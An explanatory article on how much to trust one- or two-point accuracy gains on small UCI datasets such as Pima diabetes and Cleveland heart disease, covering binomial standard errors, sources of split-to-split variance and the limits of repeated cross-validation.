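# How far to trust accuracy gains of one or two points on small UCI datasets

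## What a reported accuracy gain on a small dataset consists of

Machine-learning researchers usually support a new classification method by reporting its accuracy on public data. They train the method on some of the records in a dataset, have it label the rest, and report the percentage it labels correctly. If an older method reached 76% and the new one reaches 77% on the same dataset, the gain is one percentage point. Many claims that a new method is better than its predecessors are based on gains of one or two points, often on datasets with only a few hundred records. How well such a gain supports the claim depends on what the score measures and how many records were used to calculate it.

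### The UCI repository and its datasets

Many of these small datasets come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. David Aha created it as an ftp archive in 1987, when he was a PhD student there. *Digital Natives* (Radin, 2017), a history of one of the datasets, quotes Aha's recollection that speakers at machine-learning conferences had called several times for such a collection, but nothing suitable had appeared. Aha asked for the datasets he had read about in publications, and announced the archive once it held about 25 of them, a number he remembered only vaguely.

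The UCI repository was meant for comparing learning algorithms from the start. In an early *Summary and List of Correspondents*, Aha wrote that the databases would interest researchers who wanted to "compare and contrast" their algorithms with case studies already in the literature. On 3 March 1990, the repository held 48 databases totaling less than six megabytes and averaging roughly 120 kilobytes each (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1990). It now has 690 datasets.

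The typical dataset is a table in which each row describes one case, such as a patient or a flower. One column holds the class to predict, and the others hold features, the measured properties used to predict it. Iris, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, is among the oldest and smallest. Its page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository describes it as "an exceedingly simple domain" and lists 150 rows, 50 for each of three kinds of iris. The four features are the length and width of the sepals and petals.

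The medical sets are somewhat larger. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) has 303 rows and 13 features. It contains four databases, from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and a veterans' hospital in Long Beach, but according to its notes, machine-learning researchers had used only the Cleveland data. The diagnosis is coded from 0 to 4, and most experiments reduce it to two classes, absence (0) and presence (1 to 4).

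"Wisconsin breast cancer" can mean either of two datasets. *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) has 569 rows and 30 features computed from digitized images of cells taken from a breast mass with a fine needle. *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992) has 699 rows and nine features, each graded from 1 to 10. You can't always tell from the name which one a paper used. *Tab2Visual* (2025), which presents a deep learning method for classifying tabular data, lists a "Breast Cancer" set of 683 rows, which fits the Original set without its 16 incomplete rows.

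The Pima diabetes data describe 768 women of Pima heritage (the Pima call themselves Akimel O'odham), all at least 21 years old and from a population living near Phoenix, Arizona, according to the documentation, *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (1990). There are eight features, including plasma glucose, body mass index and age. Of the 768 women, 268 tested positive for diabetes and 500 did not. The repository received the file on 9 May 1990, according to its log, *Receiving Dates for New Databases and Domain Theories*. The file is no longer on the site, according to the documentation of mlbench's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, a copy for the statistical language R. The repository's current page titled *Diabetes* is for a different dataset, a log of insulin doses and glucose measurements. No current UCI page therefore confirms the figure of 768 rows, but the original documentation and the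 R copy both give it. Another copy, Sigillito's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, named after the donor, is on OpenML, a website where researchers share datasets. Aha told Radin that the set's modest size was part of its appeal, since "people could work with it".

Sensor datasets look larger than they are because one person contributes many rows. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012) has 10,299 rows from 30 volunteers, an average of 343 each. The volunteers carried a phone on the waist while they walked, climbed and descended stairs, sat, stood and lay down. The creators cut the phone's motion signals into 2.56-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, and computed 561 features for each window to make one row. The training data contains 21 of the volunteers (70%), and the test data contains the other nine.

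The datasets that researchers use most tend to be small, at least on OpenML. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that more than half of the most used fifth of OpenML's datasets have fewer than 1,000 rows. OpenML overlaps with UCI. For example, *Algebraic Machine Learning for Small-to-Medium Datasets Is Competitive against Strong Standard Baselines* (2026) takes its tables from OpenML, and 17 of them came originally from UCI. New work still uses very small tables. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026) includes tests on five medical datasets from UCI with between 72 and 155 rows. UCI also has large datasets, such as the sensor recordings in *Heterogeneity Activity Recognition* (2015), which have 43,930,257 rows.

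### What the score measures

Accuracy is the fraction of test cases that a method labels correctly. It needs a point of comparison, because a method can score well on uneven classes by mostly predicting the most common one. In the Pima data, a rule that predicts "no diabetes" for every woman is right 500 times out of 768, an accuracy of 65.1%.

A split divides a dataset into a training set, from which a method learns, and a test set, which the researcher keeps back to score the method. If the researcher tests on a fifth of a 768-row dataset, the training set has 614 rows and the test set has 154.

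A single split scores each method on only a fraction of the rows. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher cuts the data into k parts, tests on each part once after training on the others, and averages the k scores. Ten-fold cross-validation on the Pima data therefore means ten rounds of training on about 691 rows, and every woman appears in a test set exactly once. The procedure is well known, but many researchers don't use it. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 220 systematic reviews of machine learning in healthcare, which recorded cross-validation in fewer than 14% of the 10,963 studies covered.

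"Method" can mean either a learning algorithm or a trained model, and the difference affects what conclusions a score can support. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns training data into a classifier, including any tuning of its settings. A trained model is the fixed classifier produced by one run of that procedure. Training the same algorithm on a different 614 women produces a different model, with a somewhat different accuracy. Training it again on the same women can also change the result, because many algorithms start from random values.

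A hospital installing a diagnostic program needs to know how good one trained model is, but a research paper normally makes its claim about the learning algorithm, as Eve and colleagues point out. They define the algorithm's performance as an average over all the training sets of a given size that could be drawn from the same population, and over the algorithm's random starting values. Tuning counts as part of the algorithm if it uses only training data. A single split provides one training set, one trained model for each algorithm, and one test set to score them on.

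### Terms for uncertainty

The standard deviation measures how far individual values typically lie from their mean. The standard error measures how far an estimate, such as a mean or an accuracy score, typically lies from the true value. For the mean of n independent values, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of n.

The ages in the Pima documentation illustrate the difference. The 768 women have a mean age of 33.2 years with a standard deviation of 11.8 years. If they are a random sample from a larger population of similar women, the standard error of the mean is 11.8 / √768, or 0.43 years, so the sample estimates the population's average age to within a few months even though individual ages vary widely.

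A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The rule for a 95% interval would produce ranges that cover the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples. For the mean age, the usual rule is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 32.4 to 34.0 years.

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. In a comparison of two learning algorithms, the null hypothesis is normally that their true accuracies are equal. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. If a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses, the p-value is 0.11, because a fair coin lands on the same side eight or more times out of ten with probability 112/1024. The probability that the coin is fair is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common biased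 coins are. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

### A gain of three cases

The counts in this example of a typical gain are invented. A dataset has 768 rows, as many as the Pima data. A researcher trains an old method and a new one on the same 614 rows and tests both on the other 154. The old method gets 118 cases right, or 76.6%, and the new method gets 121 right, or 78.6%. The new method therefore gets three more cases right out of 154, a gain of 1.95 points.

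Since both methods faced the same 154 cases, the researcher can also sort the cases by which method got them right:

| | New method right | New method wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method right | 112 | 6 | 118 |
| Old method wrong | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| Total | 121 | 33 | 154 |

Both methods are right on 112 cases and both are wrong on 27, so the gain comes entirely from the remaining 15. The new method alone is right on nine of these and the old method alone on six, a difference of three cases. If the new method had misclassified three of those nine cases, the two methods would have tied.

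In a paper, this result commonly shrinks to a table of single numbers with the best one in bold:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Old method | 76.6 |
| New method | **78.6** |

A reader cannot recover the four counts from this table. The table also omits the size of the test set, the number of splits the researcher tried, and how much the scores would change on another split.

Single figures of this kind go back to the first machine-learning study of the Pima data. According to the *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* documentation, Smith and colleagues trained an early neural network called ADAP on 576 of the women in 1988 and tested it on the other 192. They reported that it correctly identified 76% of the women with diabetes (its sensitivity) and 76% of those without it (its specificity). Its accuracy was therefore also 76%, or about 146 correct answers out of 192. In the description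 of a preprocessed copy on OpenML, *Pima-Indians-Diabetes-Dataset*, the uploader reports a much higher accuracy of 92.86% with a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. That figure fits 143 correct answers out of 154.

The number of test cases also sets the smallest gain possible on a single split. The next table shows how many points one more correct answer adds to the score when a researcher holds out a fifth of the rows, rounded up to a whole case.

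| Dataset | Rows | Test cases | Points per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 30 | 3.33 |
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 303 | 61 | 1.64 |
| Breast cancer, Diagnostic | 569 | 114 | 0.88 |
| Breast cancer, Original | 699 | 140 | 0.71 |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 154 | 0.65 |
| Smartphone activity | 10,299 | 2,060 | 0.05 |

With a single 80/20 split, a gain of 1.64 points on the Cleveland data means one more patient classified correctly. On Iris, the same split cannot produce a gain of one or two points, because each flower in the test set changes accuracy by more than three points.

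## How much accuracy changes by chance from one split to another

How much a gain of one or two test cases means depends on how easily those answers could have gone the other way. On the Cleveland heart data, for example, the score depends on which 61 patients are used for testing, which leaves the other 242 for training, and on the random values the algorithm starts from. Repeating the experiment with a different split and different starting values will usually change the score. Part of the typical difference can be calculated from the size of the test set, and researchers have measured the rest by experiment.

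### Sources of variation

Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998) lists four sources of variation that a fair comparison of two learning algorithms must allow for. One is the choice of test cases. Two trained models that would do equally well on the whole population can still score differently on a particular test set, especially a small one.

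The choice of training cases matters too, because even if two algorithms are equally accurate on average, one may be more accurate than the other on a particular training set. Adding or deleting a few rows can change some models greatly. The statistician Leo Breiman called this instability and showed that it was a serious problem for decision trees, which classify a case by testing its features one after another.

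Another source is the algorithm's own randomness, such as the random weights from which a neural network usually starts.

Dietterich's last source of variation is wrong labels. If 5% of the diagnoses in a dataset are wrong, a classifier that always gave the true diagnosis would score about 95%. The number of wrong labels in a random sample of 154 cases would typically differ from its average by 2.7, or 1.8 points of accuracy.

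Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) added tuning to Dietterich's list in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Tuning is the search for good settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, and they included it because every search method involves arbitrary choices. Tuning is especially noisy on a small dataset. In the running example, a researcher might set aside a fifth of the 614 training rows, or 123 cases, to compare settings, and a different 123 might favor a different setting.

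Bouthillier and colleagues got different scores when they changed the graphics processor model or the version of a software library. On one of their five tasks, they could not reproduce a result exactly even after fixing every random choice.

### The standard error of one accuracy score

The effect of the test cases has a simple formula. Suppose that a trained model would label a fraction p of the whole population correctly. Score each test case 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that the average score is p. The variance is the average squared distance from that average. A correct answer lies 1 − p away and occurs with probability p, while a wrong one lies p away and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance for one case is therefore

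p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If the n test cases are independent, their variances add up to np(1 − p). Accuracy is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Statisticians call this the binomial standard error. Researchers don't know the true accuracy p, so they use the observed accuracy instead. For the old method in the running example, the standard error is √(0.766 × 0.234 / 154) = 0.034, or 3.4 points.

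The next table applies the formula to test sets that hold a fifth of the rows. The accuracies for the three real datasets are assumed for illustration. The last column shows the number of test cases needed for a standard error of one point.

| Dataset | Test cases | Accuracy (%) | Standard error (points) | Test cases needed for one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 30 | 95 | 4.0 | 475 |
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 61 | 83 | 4.8 | 1,411 |
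| Breast cancer, Diagnostic | 114 | 96 | 1.8 | 384 |
| Running example | 154 | 76.6 | 3.4 | 1,792 |

In every row except breast cancer, the test set would need more cases than the whole dataset contains. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, because n is under a square root.

The breast cancer scores are steadier partly because accuracy is high, which makes p(1 − p) small. *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train-Test Splitting Methods* (2026) reports a related pattern on 15 UCI datasets. The choice of splitting method made little difference where the classes were easy to separate, but mattered more where there were few rows per feature, as in one dataset with 2.8.

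A gain of one or two points is smaller than most of these standard errors. For the old method in the running example, the usual 95% interval runs from 69.9% to 83.3%, and the new method's 78.6% is well inside it.

Comparing the gain with the uncertainty of a single score overstates the noise, however, because both models were tested on the same 154 cases, and an unusually hard test set lowers both scores. The gain depends only on the 15 cases that exactly one of the two models got right. If the models were equally good, each of those cases would be like a fair coin toss, and the gain would have a standard deviation of √15, or 3.9 cases. That is 2.5 points, still more than the observed gain of 1.95 points.

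*Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) compares deep-learning methods on a small set of images, using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. The best method's score ranged from 83.8% to 88.9% across splits, and the methods' scores tended to rise and fall together. Even so, the variation between splits was about as large as the differences between the leading methods' averages, and no method came first on every split.

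The formula assumes independent test cases, so its standard error is too small when many rows come from one person, as in the smartphone data. The usual interval also works badly when there are few test cases and accuracy is near 100%. For Iris at 95%, its upper end is 102.8%. The formula's most important limit is that it treats the trained model as fixed, so it leaves out everything that might have made training turn out differently. Dietterich pointed out that it works for a classifier of any origin, even one that came from interviewing an expert.

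### The 2021 measurements on deep-learning tasks

Bouthillier and colleagues measured each source of variation separately on five deep-learning tasks. Two tasks used BERT, a language model from 2018, one to judge the sentiment of a sentence and the other to judge whether one text follows from another. The other three were classifying small photographs, outlining objects in images, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune system molecule.

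For each source of variation within training, they trained the model 200 times with different random seeds, keeping the other sources fixed. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. To vary the data, they used the bootstrap, which means drawing each training set at random from the available rows, with repeats allowed, and they tested on the rows not drawn.

Resampling the data changed the scores most. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. That is still noticeable, because half the variance means 71% of the standard deviation.

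To measure how much variance tuning causes, the researchers ran 20 independent searches with each of three search methods, allowing up to 200 trials per search. On average, tuning caused about as much variance as the starting weights. The effects overlap, so adding them up does not give the total variance.

Each bootstrap sample changes the training rows and the test rows together, so the experiment did not separate their effects, which are Dietterich's first two sources of variation. The binomial formula covers only variation from the test rows, and on the three classification tasks its estimate came close to the spread that Bouthillier and colleagues observed. They took this as a sign that the limited size of the test sets explains the effect of resampling well.

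They then compared this noise with the improvements other researchers had published on the same tasks, as recorded by Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best reported scores. The average improvement was about two standard deviations of a single result, so many published improvements were larger than typical noise, but not by much.

These models are old. Researchers have since repeated the comparison between data and seeds on other kinds of model, and the results depend on the setting.

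### When the test cases matter more than the training run

A second formula shows why the answer varies. Suppose someone trained the same algorithm many times, on different training sets and with different seeds, and could learn the true accuracy of every resulting model. Let s be the standard deviation of those accuracies. In each new experiment, chance picks both a model and a test set, and the two variances add up, very nearly:

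variance of the score = p(1 − p)/n + s²

A bigger test set shrinks the first term but not the second. In the running example, if s is one point, the standard deviation of a single score is √(3.4² + 1²), or 3.6 points, barely more than the 3.4 points from the test cases alone. With 10,000 test cases, their contribution falls to 0.4 points and the total to 1.1 points, nearly all of it from training. The two contributions are equal at about 1,800 test cases.

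How much accuracy changes by chance between splits depends on the number of independent test cases, which may be far smaller than the number of rows. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict how an action changes the state of a puzzle, such as a stack of blocks. They tested it on whole problems it had not seen. Each type of puzzle had only five to ten problems, which left one or two for testing.

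Two of the three seeds happened to pick the same test problems, so the 1.5-point difference in accuracy between those runs came from training alone. The third run, which used different test problems, differed by 11.0 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but the gap between 1.5 and 11.0 points is large.

Accuracy can also vary more across splits than across seeds on datasets with many more cases. *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) tests a method on ten splits of five graph datasets, in which the cases are linked to one another. The standard deviation was between 0.25 and 0.50 points across three seeds on a fixed split, and between 0.56 and 1.00 points across splits.

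In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a language model to reason in Greek three times with the same recipe, changing only the seed. On the same benchmark of 1,000 questions, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. Both figures exceed their estimate of the sampling error for a benchmark of that size, ±3.4 points. The range was also larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the recipe, and they had spent weeks interpreting differences of a few points between recipes.

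With s at 4.4 points, training noise is larger than the noise from the test cases once the test set has more than about 100 independent cases. But that estimate depends heavily on the one bad run. The model from that run did much worse on logic questions and left out the requested final answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Kirouane and Petrocheilos thought the bad run looked more like an occasional training failure than ordinary variation between runs.

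How large s is depends on how much of the method is random. Eve and colleagues trained several algorithms repeatedly on one fixed split of simulated data with 100 training rows. They calculated how much of the noise in the evaluation was specific to the individual run:

- For a method that draws 50 new random features each time, the share was 65%.
- For a small neural network, it was 55%.
- For ExtraTrees, which averages 200 randomized decision trees, it was 1%, because the averaging cancels most of the randomness within a single run.
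- For ridge regression, which makes no random choices, it was zero.

*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment on 13 coral samples. It measures AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The standard deviation of AUROC across seeds was 0.010 in one version and 0.021 in another when a conventional statistical test chose the features, and 0.070 when the features were chosen using the network's own gradients.

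How much results vary by chance also depends on what is measured. According to a summary in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), Picard trained an image classifier with 50 seeds in 2021, and its accuracy on the large ImageNet benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The 2026 paper's experiments measured how often researchers can prove that small changes to an input will not change the model's answer, and that figure had a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds.

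*Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (Shrivastava, 2026) is the recent study closest to small UCI tables. Shrivastava preregistered it, fixing the hypothesis and analyses before the main experiments. To compare seven ways of generating synthetic data, Shrivastava trained standard classifiers on the synthetic rows and measured their AUROC on real ones, with five seeds for each method. The comparison covered 53 combinations of dataset and training size, from eight large datasets cut down to various sizes and four small clinical ones.

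In 43 of the 53 combinations (81%), the gap between the best two methods was smaller than their standard deviation across seeds. On the Cleveland heart data, for example, the best two scored 0.922 and 0.921, with standard deviations of 0.017 and 0.021. On the Pima data, two methods tied at 0.836. Shrivastava kept the test split fixed, so these standard deviations don't include variation from the choice of test cases.

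The 81% overstates the problem for ordinary classifiers, for two reasons. Two of the seven methods are variants of SMOTE, which creates new rows by interpolating between real ones, and in some combinations these two just swapped places. Generating data also adds a random step that most classifier comparisons don't have. When Shrivastava trained the same classifiers on real rows, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.002 on the Pima data and 0.001 on the Cleveland data. On tables of this size, the seed has little effect on the results of standard classifiers, and most of the noise probably comes from the choice of rows.

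Researchers who have only one small dataset may not see all of the chance variation in accuracy, because every split reuses the same rows. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) measured a similar effect in AI agents trained by trial and error, using eight seeds on each of three independently collected batches of data. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance on any task, but the choice of batch accounted for 48% on the hardest one. On that task, the measured standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18 when subsamples of a single batch were used instead of newly collected batches. Reusing the same rows also limits what averaging over many splits of a UCI dataset can achieve.

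### Why the UCR archive still publishes a default split

Despite this noise, some maintainers of public datasets deliberately publish one fixed split. The UCR Time Series Archive, which was inspired by the UCI repository, has one official training/test split for each of its 128 datasets. Its smallest dataset has 30 test cases, so a single case changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) described a researcher whose accuracies for a standard method differed from their published ones by as much as 6% on some datasets. The method makes no random choices. It gives each test series the class of the most similar training series, after allowing for stretches in time. The differences came from rounding, because the archive's maintainers had rounded their data to six decimal places and the researcher had used eight. Often the whole difference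 came from a single test case, so rounding could also change a ranking that depends on one case.

Dau and colleagues nevertheless had a reason for fixing the split. If the archive had recommended five-fold cross-validation instead, someone who rebuilt a published method and got a slightly lower score could not easily tell whether the cause was a different division of the data or a mistake in their program. With a fixed split and a method that makes no random choices, any mismatch needs investigating. Such a mismatch revealed the rounding difference. The maintainers saw the default split as a minimum check and never meant it to rule out more thorough evaluation.

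Bouthillier and colleagues accepted that comparing algorithms on the same examples is reasonable, but objected that a test set is only a sample from the population researchers care about, so an improvement smaller than the noise in that sample may not carry over to new data. The two positions are compatible, because reproducing a calculation is a different task from estimating an algorithm's accuracy. Dau and colleagues themselves advised researchers to merge the training and test data, resample them many times and average the results. They wanted every algorithm to get the same resamples, starting with the default split and keeping its sizes and class proportions.

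They also warned that resampling is sometimes wrong. In a dataset for detecting fraudulent alcohol, the creators had kept all measurements of each bottle on the same side of the split, and a random reshuffle would undo that.

*Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of methods for tabular data, found that using a single split for each dataset barely changed the overall ranking of the methods. On several individual datasets, however, the rates at which methods beat one another shifted by more than 20%, which the paper describes as approaching random noise. Averaging across datasets steadies the overall ranking, but a claim about one small dataset involves no such averaging.

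Reusing a default split also preserves any flaws in it. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of the UCR archive, raised a concern about 41 of the 128 official splits because their training and test sets shared a source, such as the same sample or recording, or contained identical series. For another 65 datasets, there was not enough information to check.

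## What repeated splits and cross-validation can estimate

Averaging over many resamples, as Dau and colleagues advised, makes a score steadier. But as the number of splits grows, the average settles on a value that can differ by several points from the accuracy that matters for a paper's claim.

### Three targets

Suppose a researcher reports 76.6% accuracy for an algorithm on the 768-row dataset from the running example. That figure could estimate any of three quantities.

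| Target | Definition | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's accuracy | How often one particular trained model would be right across the whole population | "This program will classify about 77% of new patients correctly" |
| The algorithm's accuracy | The average accuracy of all the models the algorithm would produce from fresh samples of this size | "This algorithm learns better from such data than the older one" |
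| The dataset average | The mean score over all possible splits of these 768 rows | "Ten-fold cross-validation on this file gives 76.6%" |

Given enough time, a computer could calculate the dataset average exactly, because it depends only on the 768 rows. The other two targets depend on people who are not in the dataset. More splits of one dataset only improve the estimate of the dataset average, even when the paper's claim is about the algorithm's accuracy.

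Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise and a given set of feature values, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the model trained on all the rows. A researcher would learn just as much about that model by cross-validating a different dataset with the same feature values. The estimate is closer to the algorithm's average error over many training sets. In simulations of logistic regression, a standard classification method, the estimate did follow the individual model's error, but only weakly.

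Ten-fold cross-validation also estimates the algorithm's accuracy when trained on about 691 rows, which is usually a little lower than when trained on all 768. Using more folds narrows the gap, but repeating the ten-fold procedure does not.

### Why more splits stop helping

The noise in an average of K splits has a simple formula. Let s² be the variance of the score from one split. (Here s covers everything that makes the score vary, including the choice of test cases, and not just the training runs as in the earlier formula.) Let c be the covariance between the scores from two splits of the same dataset, which measures how far they tend to err in the same direction. The variance of a sum of K scores contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, and averaging divides the total by K²:

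variance of the average = s²/K + (K − 1)c/K

The first term shrinks toward zero as K grows, but the second approaches c. If the 768 rows include unusually many hard cases, accuracy will tend to be low on every split, and more splits cannot reveal this.

The formula requires a value for c, which Nadeau and Bengio approximated in *Inference for the Generalization Error* as the test fraction times s². They assumed, as a simplification, that whether a case gets the right label depends only on the case, not on the training rows. Under that assumption, the scores from two splits are correlated only because the splits share some test cases. Two random test sets of 154 rows out of 768 share 154 × 154 / 768 rows on average, or about 31. That is about a fifth of each test set, so the correlation between the two scores is about 0.2, and c is about 0.2 × s².

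In the running example, s was 3.6 points when training noise contributed one point. Even with infinitely many splits, the standard deviation would therefore be √0.2 × 3.6, or 1.6 points.

The spread of the K scores does not reveal an error common to all the splits, because such an error moves every score by the same amount. Nadeau and Bengio showed that the expected variance among the K scores is s² − c. In the example, the standard deviation among the scores is √0.8 × 3.6, or 3.2 points. The usual standard error divides this by √K, as if the splits were independent experiments.

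| Number of splits | True standard deviation of the average (points) | Usual standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

With K splits and a test fraction t, the true variance of the average is 1 + Kt/(1 − t) times the usual estimate. For an 80/20 split, that factor is 1 + K/4, so after 100 splits the usual variance is too small by a factor of 26 and the standard error by a factor of 5.1. The usual 95% interval would be the average plus or minus 0.6 points, when it should be plus or minus 3.2.

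Nadeau and Bengio called their approximation naive and warned that it could be too high or too low, because the training rows affect which cases a model gets right. Their corrected resampled t-test increases the observed variance by the same factor.

### Why no formula recovers the missing variance exactly

The errors on individual test cases do not, in general, give an unbiased estimate of the covariance. Bengio and Grandvalet's *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* proves that no formula applied to one run of k-fold cross-validation can estimate the variance of the result without bias for every algorithm and every population.

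Their argument begins with the ingredients of that variance. Score each case 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. With n cases in folds of m cases each, the variance of the average is a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the variance of one case's error, with weight 1/n
- the covariance between two cases in the same fold, with weight (m − 1)/n
- the covariance between two cases in different folds, with weight (n − m)/n

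These weights add up to 1. Any formula that estimates a variance or covariance has to multiply errors together, and the expected value of every such product also contains the square of the unknown true error rate. That square cancels only if the weights add up to 0, so they can't also add up to 1.

One run of cross-validation produces one average, and we cannot tell from one average how much such averages vary. Bengio and Grandvalet pointed out that running it again with new folds doesn't help, because the second run uses the same rows and so isn't independent of the first. Nadeau and Bengio had a similar result for random splits, and *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) covers both kinds of splitting.

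Bengio and Grandvalet concluded that ignoring the covariances between errors could bias a variance estimate by as much as the variance itself. In their simulations of linear regression with 30 features, the covariance between folds contributed heavily to the variance when samples were small. When they added outliers, it contributed about as much as the variance of single errors, even with 20 rows per fitted parameter.

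The theorem rules out a variance formula that is right on average in every situation, but a formula can still be close enough in most situations or tend to overestimate the variance. An unbiased estimate is also possible when the training sets are small. Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013), in *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators*, showed that one exists if the dataset has at least twice as many rows as the training set, plus two. With 768 rows, the training sets could have at most 383, so the estimate would apply to the algorithm trained on only about half the data.

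### Narrower intervals that miss more often

Vanwinckelen and Blockeel (2012), in *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation*, tested what happens when researchers ignore the dependence between splits. They treated each of nine UCI datasets, with between 3,196 and 48,842 rows, as a complete population and drew a random sample of 200 rows from it, as if a researcher had no other data. They ran ten-fold cross-validation on the sample once, ten times and thirty times, and calculated a 95% interval from each result. Then they trained a model on all 200 rows and measured its accuracy on the rest of the population. They repeated the experiment with samples of 1,000 rows.

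They used two algorithms, C4.5, which builds decision trees, and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. Counting the intervals that failed to contain the model's true accuracy gives these totals out of nine:

| Algorithm and sample size | One round | Ten rounds | Thirty rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5, 200 rows | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Naive Bayes, 200 rows | 2 | 6 | 8 |
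| C4.5, 1,000 rows | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 rows | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Across the four rows of the table, the intervals missed 7 times out of 36 after one round and 29 times after thirty rounds. Correct intervals would have missed about twice. Each count comes from a single sample per dataset, so another draw would change individual entries but would be unlikely to remove a difference this large.

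Most of the misses happened because the intervals were too narrow. On the Adult dataset with C4.5 and 200 rows, one round gave 72.0%, with an interval from 65.8% to 78.2% that included the true accuracy of 76.1%. Thirty rounds gave almost the same estimate, 72.1%, but the interval ran only from 71.0% to 73.3% and missed the true accuracy. The binomial formula gives that width for 6,000 independent test cases, although the sample still had only 200 rows. If the thirty-round intervals for C4.5 had been as wide as the single-round ones, they would have missed on two datasets instead of eight.

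Repeating cross-validation improved the accuracy estimates, but only up to a point. For C4.5 with 200 rows, the estimate was off by an average of 3.8 points after one round, 2.9 after ten and 3.0 after thirty. More than half of the improvement came from one dataset. When an interval missed the true accuracy, it was usually too low, as expected when cross-validation trains on 180 rows and the final model trains on 200.

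Vanwinckelen and Blockeel concluded that repeated cross-validation is not useful for judging how well a particular model will do in practice. The confidence intervals from many repetitions describe the average accuracy estimate over possible splits of the dataset, which is rarely of interest.

### What repeated splitting does improve

Eve and colleagues instead recommend that researchers "split repeatedly". They call their measure of the benefit the variance-equivalent test sample gain. A gain of 5 means that averaging over K splits reduces the noise from the test cases as much as a single test set five times as large would.

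A simulation measured the gain from repeated splits on a regression task with 1,000 training rows and test sets that held a fifth of the data. Another 100,000 simulated rows were used to measure each trained model's true performance, and the whole experiment was repeated 1,000 times. After 200 splits, the gain was 4.8 for ridge regression, 4.9 for ExtraTrees, 10 for a small neural network and 15 for the method that draws new random features each time.

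The two lowest gains match Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, which implies a gain of K/(1 + (K − 1)t) for K splits and a test fraction of t. With 200 splits and a test fraction of 0.2, the gain is 4.9, and more splits cannot raise it above 5. When an algorithm makes nearly the same mistakes after every training run, testing a row again adds little information. The neural network and the random-features method make different mistakes each time, so each new test of a row adds some information, and the approximation underestimates their gains.

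On real data, the gains reached about 11 after 20 splits. Those experiments used image classifiers on tissue scans and language models on user reviews, and none used small tables like those in UCI. With only 5 to 100 simulated training rows, the gains were lower but still rising after 20 splits.

Each extra split requires another training run, so Eve and colleagues also propose a statistic for deciding when to stop, called the redundancy. After three splits, a researcher takes each pair of splits, finds the rows that both used for testing, and calculates the correlation between the two models' errors on those rows. The redundancy, w, is the average of these correlations multiplied by the test fraction. The gain after K splits is about K/(1 + (K − 1)w).

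With a test fraction of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9, w is 0.18, and the gain is 4.5 after 20 splits and can never exceed 5.6. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain after 20 splits is 9.3 and the limit is 16.7, so it's worth continuing. Eve and colleagues tested the statistic on 243 simulated setups they had set aside in advance. None of the runs in the top third for redundancy after three splits reached a gain of 8 after 20. The statistic needs at least four or five test cases per split, and it doesn't work for AUROC because AUROC can't be broken down into errors on single rows.

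Training repeatedly on one fixed split, a common practice with neural networks, averages out the noise from the algorithm's random choices. It can't replace repeated splits or cross-validation, though, because every run is tested on the same cases.

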